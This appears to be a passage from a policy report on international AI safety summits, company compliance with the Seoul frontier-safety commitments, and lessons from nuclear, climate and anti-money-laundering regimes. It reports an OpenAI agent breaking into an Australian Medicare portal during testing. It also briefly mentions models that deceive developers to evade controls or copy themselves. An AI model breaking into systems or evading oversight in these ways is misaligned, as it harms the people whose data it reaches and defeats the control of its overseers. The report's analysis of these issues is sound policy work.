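Brazil is the clearest example of a developing country that does not regard regulation as a luxury. Like the EU's AI Act, the Brazilian Senate's bill bans some uses of AI and sets duties for high-risk ones. It also requires companies to pay creators whose work they use to train models. In July 2025 Brazil hosted the summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. The group's leaders called for global AI governance with the UN at its centre, an idea the United States rejects completely.

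Kenya has been more involved in technical work on safety. It was the only developing country among the founding members of the institute network, so its officials have a place in joint tests, unlike those of India and Brazil. Kenya also has an interest as a supplier of labour. Kenyan contractors have labelled violent and abusive text to help make AI models safer, some for less than $2 an hour, and for these workers AI safety includes decent working conditions.

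South Africa used its 2025 G20 presidency to put AI for Africa on the agenda, but it did not endorse the New Delhi text. That alone does not prove that it objected to the text.

These differences seem to depend less on income than on what each country can hope to build and how much bargaining power its market provides. India can expect to produce capable models and can offer companies more than a billion customers. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, will almost certainly remain a buyer. A limit on frontier models could one day restrict Indian companies, but it would protect Barbados without blocking anything the country was likely to build.

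### India's aims in New Delhi

India wanted the 2026 summit to show that a developing country could set the agenda. It was the first developing country to host a summit in the series, and it presented access to AI as a concern of the whole global South. The focus on access also suited India's plans for its own AI industry. In 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of more than $1 billion, which among other things rents chips to start-ups and researchers at subsidised prices. The summit gave Indian developers an audience for their models, and two conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, announced investments of around $100 billion each during the summit week, spread over several years.

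India's domestic policy follows the same priorities. The guidelines of November 2025 include "innovation over restraint" among their principles and rely mostly on existing laws. They also address safety by calling for a national database of AI incidents and giving a role to India's AI safety institute. But a government that favors innovation over restraint at home had little reason to seek stronger rules from its guests, and the declaration's emphasis on voluntary measures suited both India and the United States.

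India has also avoided taking sides. It joined the other BRICS leaders in supporting a central role for the UN in 2025, then signed the American-led Pax Silica Declaration in February 2026. Both decisions make sense for a country that wants a voice in global rules and a reliable supply of American chips. They also make India an imperfect representative of countries that have no engineers or investors to offer.

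### The Bridgetown summit

Nine months later, Barbados and the UN held a summit with "safety" in its title. On 23 November 2026, more than 250 people from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to Tan. The UN had expected about 150, some of them online. Before the summit, Global Issues reported that ministers from Norway and Finland would attend, that a senior diplomat would represent the United States, and that the organisers expected Chinese experts. The programme left out military uses of AI and devoted one roundtable to access, inclusion and languages.

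The organisers planned for pledges and calls to action but not for a negotiated text, which spared them weeks of bargaining over wording. Attendance is therefore no evidence of agreement, and in particular we can infer little from the American presence about whether the United States accepts the results.

The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also wanted stronger institutions for managing AI risks, and Mottley said they had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, thought the summit had heeded the September Call (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on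 AI Safety* (2026)).

#### Shared pools of chips

The most practical proposal was to guarantee every country a basic level of computing power through regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would jointly provide these pools. In the Caribbean, for example, a dozen countries might share one data centre, with each receiving a certain number of computing hours. Researchers in Barbados could use their hours to adapt an open model to the local creole or to test a product that the government wanted to buy.

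Sharing a pool of chips makes sense for small countries because each would leave its own chips idle much of the time. But the members would have to agree on who pays for electricity, whose privacy law applies and who goes first when demand is high. They would also need money to replace the chips after a few years. The pool would be far too small to train a frontier model, so countries could support it and still favour strict limits on such models.

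#### A buyer's right to switch off

In a public conversation with UN Secretary-General António Guterres, Mottley agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She wanted this to be "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

If a ministry uses a model through the developer's servers, the contract could require the developer to block all the ministry's accounts within minutes of a request. The ministry would need a list of every service that depends on the model and a way to run each one without it. Shutting off the model is harder for a whole country, because a bank may unknowingly use it through another company's software. Even a perfect shutdown would only stop use within Barbados, not attacks from abroad.

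The demand is nevertheless modest and fairly easy to defend. The American government has already shown that it can cut off foreign users when it sees a danger to itself. Mottley is asking for buyers to have a similar power to protect themselves. Unlike a limit on what companies may develop, this power does not require a treaty and can begin with a clause in a public contract.

#### Who pays for the damage

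Mottley also agreed that a frontier developer should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. The example is realistic, since an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website during testing that year. A Barbadian court could order the developer to pay, but if the company had no property in the country, the bank would probably need an American court to enforce the judgment. The bank would also have to prove which company's agent did the damage, which may be impossible without the developer's records.

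A government could reduce both problems by requiring developers to hold insurance and preserve their agents' records before they sell to local customers. A company might leave a small market rather than comply, so the requirement would be more credible if many countries adopted it together. In a video message to the summit, President Macron suggested that companies should have to agree to the principles of the November Paris Declaration before they get access to markets. Mottley warned that "the horse has already bolted" and that only governments willing to legislate could control the concentration of power in AI.

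The companies have their own reasons to care about poorer markets. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but also that it needed to spread faster in the global South. Microsoft sells cloud services and would benefit from that spread.

#### Guterres's request for a framework

Guterres asked governments to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks and to develop it within a year. According to allAfrica, it would include:

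- shared safety measures, with clear safeguards and standards;
- common approaches to testing;
- basic requirements for transparency;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
- support so that every country can put these into practice.

He also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses, so that others could avoid the same dangers. He has proposed a global fund for capacity building to help pay for the support. Amandeep Gill described the framework as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions, rather than a treaty or regulation.

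A common test could be valuable to a small state even without legal force. A regulator with five employees could use it instead of inventing its own, and could compare its results with those from Singapore or Britain. The request for independent oversight is more ambitious, because outside evaluators cannot properly examine a closed model unless the developer gives them access, and a voluntary framework cannot force it to. The US government could require American developers to cooperate, but it has opposed any international system of control.

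Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework for almost all of the year Guterres allowed for it. The Geneva summit in June 2027 will come a little more than halfway through that period.

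## Whether companies and governments kept their summit promises

A framework like the one Guterres wants would depend, at least at first, on companies and governments keeping promises that nobody can enforce. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are the best available test of whether they do, because outside researchers have since checked the results.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

When the British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies had signed. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral (France), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), Naver and Samsung (South Korea), and Zhipu AI (China), now known as Z.ai. Magic and Nvidia, both American, and 01.AI and Minimax, both Chinese, joined later. The UK government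 last added names to the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policy documents, contains five main promises. The companies would:

- publish a safety framework for severe risks by the Paris summit;
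- assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and check whether their models had crossed them;
- not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds;
- tell the public how they were doing this, and share more sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

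Meta's framework shows what a threshold can look like. One outcome Meta wants to prevent is an AI model breaking into a large company's fully updated, well-protected network from start to finish without human help. Under the Seoul commitments, Meta has to check whether a model could do this. If it could, and no safeguard reduced the risk enough, Meta would have to hold the model back.

Only the promise to publish a framework had a deadline. The companies agreed that their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided they publish their reasons, and that they may withhold commercially sensitive information. No government or outside body was responsible for checking whether they kept their promises.

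### Who published a framework

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists the frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which had entries for 12 of the 20 signers in December 2025. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

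The same six companies were missing from METR's list of published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. Twelve companies had therefore published a framework roughly on time, though xAI's was still a draft. None of the other six published one in the next nine months.

Mistral and Zhipu signed a promise about frontier AI when they could have declined, as other companies did. That weakens any argument that their frameworks are late because the commitments apply only to frontier models and theirs are not among the most capable. When a later assessment gave Mistral a failing grade, the company replied that such ratings penalise open models. It publishes its models' weights, so customers can add their own safety controls and outsiders can examine the models, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported. The point about openness is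 fair, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a framework. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires companies to give the AI Office a framework, so regulators may have seen one that the public has not.

### How good the frameworks are

The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion was scored from 0 to 100 percent, with 0 meaning that the framework did not mention the subject. A firm promise earned more than a phrase such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

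The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8. The criteria are much more demanding than the Seoul commitments, so the scores don't measure how much of their promises the companies kept. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and accept that a young industry will score badly on it. They also calculated that a company would score 54 percent, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion. Most companies could therefore do far better without devising new provisions.

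The Seoul text states that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached," but all 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. Most did not make clear who has the final say over a decision to stop, and seven did not mention internal audits.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, on evidence up to 3 June 2026. No company got more than a C+ overall. The grades are informed opinions, since the experts decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Axios noted that several of the experts share the institute's concerns about advanced AI, so the harshest grades might have been milder with a different panel.

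The table combines the two assessments. Stelling and colleagues scored only published frameworks, while the institute also graded companies without one.

| Company | Framework published | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade from the Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before Seoul | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | Before Seoul | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Before Seoul | 20% | C |
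| G42 | After Seoul | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | After Seoul | 21% | C− |
| Amazon, Microsoft | After Seoul | 18% each | Not graded |
| xAI | After Seoul | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | After Seoul | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic, Naver, Cohere | After Seoul | 11%, 10%, 8% | Not graded |
| IBM, Samsung | In part | None | Not graded |
| Zhipu | No | None | D− |
| Mistral | No | None | F |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Technology Innovation Institute | No | None | Not graded |
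| Alibaba (did not sign) | No | None | D− |
| DeepSeek (did not sign) | No | None | F |

G42's relatively high score deserves some caution, because SaferAI helped to write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

There is little sign of general improvement. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic scored 2.64 overall on a scale where an A is worth 4, and a year later it scored 2.66. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each rose by less than 0.3 points, which could easily be due to changes in the panel and the list of indicators. Those changes are less likely to explain xAI's fall from 1.23 to 0.65.

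### Whether companies follow their frameworks

A company can publish a good framework and then ignore it. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety evaluations, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, where developers normally report such results. The draft framework had also included specific thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, published in August, left those thresholds out. xAI did not break a rule it had formally adopted, because the thresholds were only in a draft, but a threshold is of little use if the company can remove it after a model has crossed it.

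Several companies have also retreated from the promise to hold back a dangerous model, the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute's experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came too close to a danger threshold. OpenAI's framework now leaves room to adjust its requirements if competitors release dangerous models without similar safeguards. According to the institute, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, replaced a binding promise to pause with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. METR's *Published company policies* lists eight earlier and later versions of that policy, so what Anthropic has promised depends on the date.

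The companies have a serious argument for this change. If one careful developer stops and the others continue, a less careful company may produce an equally dangerous model a few months later. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they support the option of slowing down or pausing if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. But competition was just as real in May 2024, when they signed the Seoul commitments without any such condition.

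It is open to dispute whether the companies have broken their commitments. They can point to the sentence that allows their approaches to evolve. On a plain reading, though, a promise not to deploy a model is different from a promise to consider withholding it. The Seoul text also requires companies to explain changes publicly, and Stelling and colleagues found several cases in which a company had weakened a commitment without a clear justification.

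The less dramatic promises are harder to judge, because outsiders mostly see what the companies choose to publish. The closest thing to a systematic check is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers a different set of promises, which companies made to President Biden from July 2023 onwards, but the Seoul text repeats all eight of them as "current best practices", including testing by outsiders and protecting model weights from theft.

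Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from 16 companies up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI had the highest score, 83 percent, and Apple the lowest, 13 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero, including the Seoul signers Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta and Nvidia. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, and there are good reasons to keep security details secret.

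Independent reviewers with access to a company's records could settle such questions. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) explains how. A reviewer could grade each promise as the company wrote it, but vague promises would require a lot of interpretation. Alternatively, the reviewer and the company could first turn each promise into specific controls, as financial auditors do. For example, a promise to protect model weights might become a rule that two employees must approve every download. The reviewer would then pick a hundred downloads from the company's logs and count how many had both approvals.

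The Future of Life Institute's experts found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Anthropic has promised outside reviews of whether it follows its own procedures, but the experts marked it down for having had no independent audit.

### What the governments delivered

The governments at Seoul also made promises, and the main one concerned risk thresholds. Each company was setting its own, so one might release a model that another would have kept back. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

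The UK government's press release about the ministers' statement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, announced that countries had agreed for the first time "to develop shared risk thresholds". This was much firmer than the statement itself, which expressed only an ambition to develop proposals. The governments still had a clear task with a deadline, and they did not complete it. They brought no shared thresholds to Paris, and no later summit has produced any.

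France's choice of agenda is part of the explanation, but setting thresholds was also difficult. The ministers named two dangerous abilities: helping people make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. To set a threshold for weapons, governments might ask how much more progress beginners make with the model than with ordinary internet searches. Measuring this requires a human uplift trial, an experiment that compares the two groups. The Future of Life Institute's experts found in 2026 that none of the nine companies had run such a trial on the flagship model under review. Even governments willing to set a threshold would have had little data for choosing one.

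India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, described the world's risk management frameworks as "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks, in his foreword to the 2026 scientific report by Bengio and colleagues. The declaration his government released later that month did not address the problem.

The ministers did better on their other plans. The full scientific report came out before the Paris summit, as they had hoped, and the institute network has done some of the planned work on common testing.

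The ministers also recognised that governments had a role in setting domestic frameworks for managing frontier risks. The EU already had its AI Act. The government Britain elected two months after the Seoul summit had promised to regulate the development of the most powerful models, but *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that it had not yet done so. Governments kept the promises that required experts and a modest budget, but made much less progress on those that would have restricted companies.

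### Whether the companies would have acted anyway

Some companies had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had detailed policies before they signed the Seoul commitments. The summit therefore cannot explain why these three companies wrote frameworks, although Google DeepMind published its own only days earlier and may have done so with the summit in mind.

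The other nine are better evidence that the summit influenced companies. Companies as different as Amazon, Naver and G42 published their first framework in the nine months between the Seoul summit and the weeks after the Paris summit, several of them just before Paris opened. If they had been responding only to the technology or to their customers, they would probably have published at more scattered times. The deadline is the most likely reason for the timing, and some of these companies might not have published a framework at all without it.

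However, the nine later frameworks are less substantial. Stelling and colleagues gave them a median score of 16 percent, compared with 34, 33 and 20 percent for the three earlier companies. One would expect this if some companies mainly wanted to have a document ready in time.

Companies that did not sign make a poor comparison group. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not sign and have not published a framework, but neither have the three Chinese companies that signed. A missing framework also does not prove that a Chinese company does no safety work. Chinese developers answer mainly to their own regulators, who require security assessments before a public release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that in December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Baidu, signed separate safety commitments under a state-backed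 industry alliance. The companies pledged to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but has not published the results.

Nearly all the leading American developers signed, so they don't provide a comparison group of non-signers either. Signing was also voluntary, so the companies that signed may already have been planning to publish a safety framework. The Seoul commitments probably led more companies to publish one, but there is no comparable evidence that they made any company hold back a model.

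### From voluntary promises to state law

Two American states have since turned part of the Seoul commitments into law. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and to follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. The laws also cover large developers that did not sign the commitments.

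A Californian developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The fine is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The legal duty may matter more, because a safety team can now tell its managers that ignoring the framework would be illegal as well as embarrassing. An Illinois law goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, which could provide the outside check that the Seoul commitments lacked.

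The laws have the same weakness as the voluntary system, because each company still writes its own framework. If Anthropic replaces a promise to pause with a promise to consider pausing, California can only enforce the weaker version. Neither state sets its own danger threshold. The laws enforce the promise to publish a framework but not the promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high.

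The Seoul summit's influence on these laws is uncertain. In February 2024, three months before the summit, the Californian legislator Scott Wiener introduced a bill that would have required developers to write safety protocols. The governor vetoed it that September, and Wiener then wrote Senate Bill 53. But by 2025 most of the large American developers had published a framework, either because of the Seoul deadline or earlier. Requiring one by law added little to what they already did, which may have made the bill easier to pass. The summit's influence on the EU's Code of Practice is more direct, since the code's drafters built on the summit commitments.

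### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, during testing. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. Australia had endorsed the ministers' statement at Seoul, and OpenAI had signed the companies' commitments. This raises the question of whether OpenAI broke a summit promise by not telling Australia sooner.

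Saying nothing to Australia about an incident would probably not have broken any promise OpenAI made in Seoul. The Seoul commitments contain no duty to report an incident, and no time limit. Companies agreed to "work toward information sharing" and to share sensitive details about their safety measures with trusted bodies, including their home governments. The text defines a home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for OpenAI is the United States. The ministers at Seoul encouraged developers to "remedy adverse impacts" but did not ask them to notify anyone. The declarations from Bletchley and New Delhi contain no duty to report incidents either.

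When the Future of Life Institute asked about its reporting policy that spring, OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any external body. Google DeepMind aims to inform the appropriate authorities if one of its models poses a serious public safety risk that it has not brought under control. Anthropic has a procedure for reporting incidents under Californian and EU law. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members have agreed to warn one another about threats and weaknesses. The forum has announced that they have done so, but has not revealed which companies shared what. Under that arrangement, OpenAI's competitors could hear about a problem before the government whose system it affected.

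California's law was already in force in June, but it would probably not have helped. It gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and most of the events that count involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. A break-in at a data portal would not normally qualify. Even if it had, OpenAI would have reported it to California officials, who have no duty to Australian patients. New York's law sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it had not taken effect and defines incidents similarly. The EU's Code of Practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but the reports go to European authorities.

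The delay therefore reflected a gap in the rules more than a broken promise. Filling that gap would be much easier than agreeing on risk thresholds. Governments could ask companies to promise to tell a country's government within 72 hours of finding out that one of their agents has entered that country's systems without permission. The promise would be easy to understand, and the affected government could check the dates afterwards. The November Paris Declaration, signed about two months after Australia learned of the breach, does at least include shared alerts about serious incidents.

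## Whether non-binding agreements in other fields led to stronger ones

Supporters of the AI summits often say that non-binding commitments become stronger over time. Governments may replace a voluntary text with a treaty, or they may start to treat it as an obligation even though its legal status has not changed. Efforts to secure nuclear material, cut greenhouse gas emissions and stop money laundering all relied on voluntary commitments, and have run long enough to show whether either happened.

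### The Nuclear Security Summits

In April 2009 President Barack Obama called for a worldwide effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. Terrorists cannot produce highly enriched uranium or plutonium themselves, but they might steal enough for a crude bomb. Obama hosted the first summit of leaders in Washington in 2010, and others followed in Seoul (2012), The Hague (2014) and Washington (2016). In all, 53 countries took part.

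The summits' joint communiqués were cautious because every country had to agree to them. The organisers also expected each leader to arrive with a national pledge, known as a "house gift". In 2010, for example, Ukraine promised to give up enough highly enriched uranium for four bombs, and the last of it left the country in March 2012. From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges, or "gift baskets", on subjects such as smuggling and insider threats, which let them go further than all the countries at the summit would accept.

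Counts of the pledges vary. The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) reports that countries made more than 260 national commitments at the first three summits and had carried out over three quarters of them. Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly (2018), in *The Nuclear Security Summits*, count more than 935 over all four, or about 18 per country. Much of the evidence comes from governments' reports about themselves, and governments had rejected a common reporting form before the Seoul summit.

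The removal of nuclear material is better evidence. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Security Summits*, the process led countries to recover or eliminate over 1,500 kilograms of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The UK government put the amount removed at almost 3,000 kilograms. Even the lower figure is enough for dozens of bombs. The number of countries with such material fell from more than 50 at one time to 22 by 2018. But Kutchesfahani and colleagues list 14 countries that got rid of their highly enriched uranium between the end of 2010 and 2017, so at least half of the decline came earlier. The United States had been helping countries remove material since the 1990s.

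The nuclear security summits also helped bring a treaty amendment into force. In 2005 governments had agreed to amend the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which until then mainly covered material in international transport. The amendment extended it to material in storage and use, but could not take effect until 101 countries had ratified it. The White House counted more than 80 ratifications between 2009 and the spring of 2016, and the amendment took effect that May.

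By 2018, 47 of the 53 summit countries had ratified the amendment, compared with roughly two thirds (69) of the original convention's other members. Attending a summit therefore seems to have made some difference, though countries that cared about nuclear security were also more likely to be invited. The summits did not turn a non-binding agreement into a binding one in this case, because diplomats had finished negotiating the amendment five years before the first summit.

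A joint pledge from 2014 came closer to producing binding rules. Its signatories promised to write the voluntary security guidelines of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) into national rules and to invite foreign experts to review their arrangements. China and India joined in 2016, bringing the total to 38 countries by the White House's count. But Laura Holgate, who had been the chief American negotiator for the summits, wrote two years later that there had been little action on the pledge since.

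### After the last nuclear summit

By 2016 the leaders were tired of summits and agreed to stop holding them. According to the Obama administration (2016), they left behind action plans for five international bodies and set up a contact group of officials, whose tasks included assessing whether countries had kept their pledges. The United States hoped that governments would bring new pledges to the IAEA's ministerial meetings instead, but most did not do so at the December 2016 meeting. Holgate observed that working-level officials "often seem to have forgotten about the pledges their leaders made". She also blamed Russian efforts to undermine anything that looked like a legacy of the summits.

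Funding was another weakness. In 2016 the IAEA's regular budget provided about 5 million euros for nuclear security and voluntary contributions provided about 47 million, so countries could cut most of the programme's funding without breaking any promise. The Lowy Institute's *Ten years after nuclear security summits, what now?* found that the agency's nuclear security work still depended on voluntary funding a decade later.

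The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that grades countries on nuclear security, found substantial improvement between 2012 and 2018 and then a marked slowdown. NTI researcher Neakrase linked the slowdown to the loss of the summits' "driving force". In its latest index, NTI (2026) reports worse conditions in both the United States and Russia, which together have 79 percent of all weapons-usable nuclear material. The American score fell by more than any country's ever had between editions, mainly because the US nuclear regulator had lost some of its independence, which another summit might not have prevented.

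War also damaged cooperation against nuclear terrorism. The United States and Russia founded an initiative in 2006 that grew to 89 members, but it paused after Russia invaded Ukraine. Its successor has 63 countries (NTI, 2026), but Russia, China and India have not joined.

The results that lasted came mostly from actions a country had to take only once. Ukraine's uranium has been removed, and a country that ratifies a treaty remains bound by it unless it withdraws. Training guards, checking staff and updating defences against hackers need attention every year, and this work suffered when leaders stopped asking about it.

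### From Copenhagen to the Paris Agreement

Climate diplomacy began with binding law. The UN's 1992 climate convention set up yearly conferences and a permanent secretariat, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol gave rich countries legally binding emissions targets. The protocol set no targets for China or India, and the United States never ratified it. At Copenhagen in December 2009, governments failed to agree on a binding successor. Instead, a small group of leaders, including Obama and China's premier, Wen Jiabao, wrote a three-page accord that invited each country to submit its own pledge for 2020.

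Several governments objected to the Copenhagen Accord, so the full conference only "took note" of it, as governments later did with several documents in New Delhi. But the accord had an annex with blank tables for countries' targets and a deadline of 31 January 2010. The United States, the EU, China, India and Brazil submitted numbers. A year later in Cancún, governments brought the pledges into the UN process and agreed on regular reporting. In 2011 they set 2015 as the deadline for a new agreement with legal force, and they met that deadline in Paris.

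The Paris Agreement is a treaty, but only part of it is strict:

| Legally binding | Left to each country |
|---|---|
| Preparing and submitting a climate pledge every five years | How large the promised cut is |
| Reporting on emissions and progress | Whether the country achieves it |
| Taking part in reviews of those reports | Which policies it uses |

A committee under the Paris Agreement looks into cases where countries fall behind, but it cannot punish them. The American negotiators had insisted on voluntary targets, partly because a treaty with binding ones would have needed the Senate's approval. Governments therefore made the procedure for pledges binding but left their content voluntary. The agreement was more binding than the Copenhagen Accord, but in one respect less so for the rich countries with Kyoto targets, because those targets had been binding.

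The policies in place when governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015 pointed to just under 4°C of warming this century. Current policies point to just under 3°C, according to IISD's *New NDCs Narrow Emissions Gap but Gap Remains Large*, which summarises the UN Environment Programme's annual assessment. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* reports that the UN programme gives the agreement much of the credit.

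The Paris Agreement probably deserves only part of the credit. Solar panels and batteries became far cheaper over the same decade, thanks partly to German subsidies and Chinese factories that predate the agreement. Countries would have built many of those panels without a treaty. But having to submit a new target every five years gave governments a regular occasion to adopt policies that used them.

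The latest round of climate pledges added little. If countries keep all of them, warming would reach 2.3–2.5°C, compared with 2.6–2.8°C in the previous year's estimate. *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of that improvement to changes in method and expects the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to cancel another 0.1°C. Global emissions rose by 2.3 percent in 2024.

Making it legally binding to submit pledges also evidently did not ensure that governments would do so on time. New pledges were due in 2025 (Tandon and Keating, 2025, in *UNEP*). *New climate pledges fail to ‘move the needle’ on warming*, in Down To Earth, reported that only 60 parties, which produce 63 percent of the world's emissions, had submitted theirs by the time of the assessment that autumn.

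### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 with the European Commission and eight other countries, most of them European. A year later it issued forty recommendations against money laundering, such as requiring banks to check who their customers are. It later added measures against the financing of terrorism. The recommendations are not binding under international law, but most governments have since written them into national law in some form.

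Peer review is the main reason. Officials from other countries visit, read the laws, interview regulators and banks, and grade the country on each recommendation and on how well its system works in practice. A government with poor grades usually gets about a year to improve. If it falls short, the FATF may put it on a public "grey list" and agree an action plan with it. Countries that don't cooperate can end up on a "black list". A country leaves the grey list once it completes its plan and inspectors confirm this on site.

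Grey-listing does not prohibit any transaction. But suppose a bank in a listed country relies on a bank in New York to make payments in dollars. The New York bank must now examine those payments more closely, and American regulators may fine it if it misses something. It may raise its fees or close the account. Importers and families who receive money from abroad then complain to their own government. The political scientist Julia Morse, who later co-wrote the memo on the future of the AI summits, calls this "market enforcement".

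Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) estimate in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* that grey-listing reduces banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. To separate the effect of the list from that of a country's bad reputation, they also compared flows just before and just after the FATF published its decisions, and found a drop of similar size. When a country left the list, only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows came back.

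Other estimates vary widely. Kida and Paetzold (2021) used machine learning in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* and also found a large fall. White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* cites an estimate of 7.6 percent of GDP from research that also used machine learning. But an older study of 38 tax havens, which Lagarda and Verastegui review, found little effect on the havens' share of financial business. Listed countries differ from others in many ways, so the size of the effect is hard to measure.

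The FATF shows that a voluntary standard can become costly to ignore without becoming a treaty. It is less clear that the standard has reduced crime. Lagarda and Verastegui measured financial flows rather than money laundering, and they cite research arguing that the grey list can trap developing countries in superficial compliance. The losses fell mainly on emerging and developing economies, and the FATF has never grey-listed the United States.

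### How researchers score G7 and G20 promises

The G7 and G20 have no treaty or permanent secretariat, so their declarations resemble the AI summits' more closely than the FATF's recommendations do. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has tracked compliance with G7 promises since the 1990s, and a sister group does the same for the G20. After each summit, researchers select a set of important commitments from the declaration, often around twenty out of more than a hundred. They then look at what each member did before the next summit and score it:

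- +1 for full or nearly full compliance;
- 0 for partial compliance or work in progress;
- −1 for failing to comply or doing the opposite.

The group averages these scores and converts them to percentages, with −1 as 0 percent and +1 as 100 percent. The long-run average is roughly 75 percent for the G7 and slightly lower for the G20. These averages make compliance look better than it is, because a member that only partly complied with every commitment would still score 50 percent.

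Using an older method, the economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels got a much lower result. They examined economic promises from the summits of 1975 to 1989, such as those on growth and inflation, and found that leaders had delivered about a third of what they promised. They compared results with targets, whereas the Toronto researchers mostly ask whether a government took relevant action, which is easier than meeting a target.

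Under either method, a high score may only mean that governments promised what they already planned, which is the problem Downs and colleagues illustrated with the school orchestras. The scores are still useful for comparing kinds of promises. After studying the G8's health commitments from 1996 to 2006, the Toronto researcher John Kirton and colleagues advised leaders to define such promises better and give them a one-year deadline. They also recommended regular meetings of health ministers and support from the World Health Organization.

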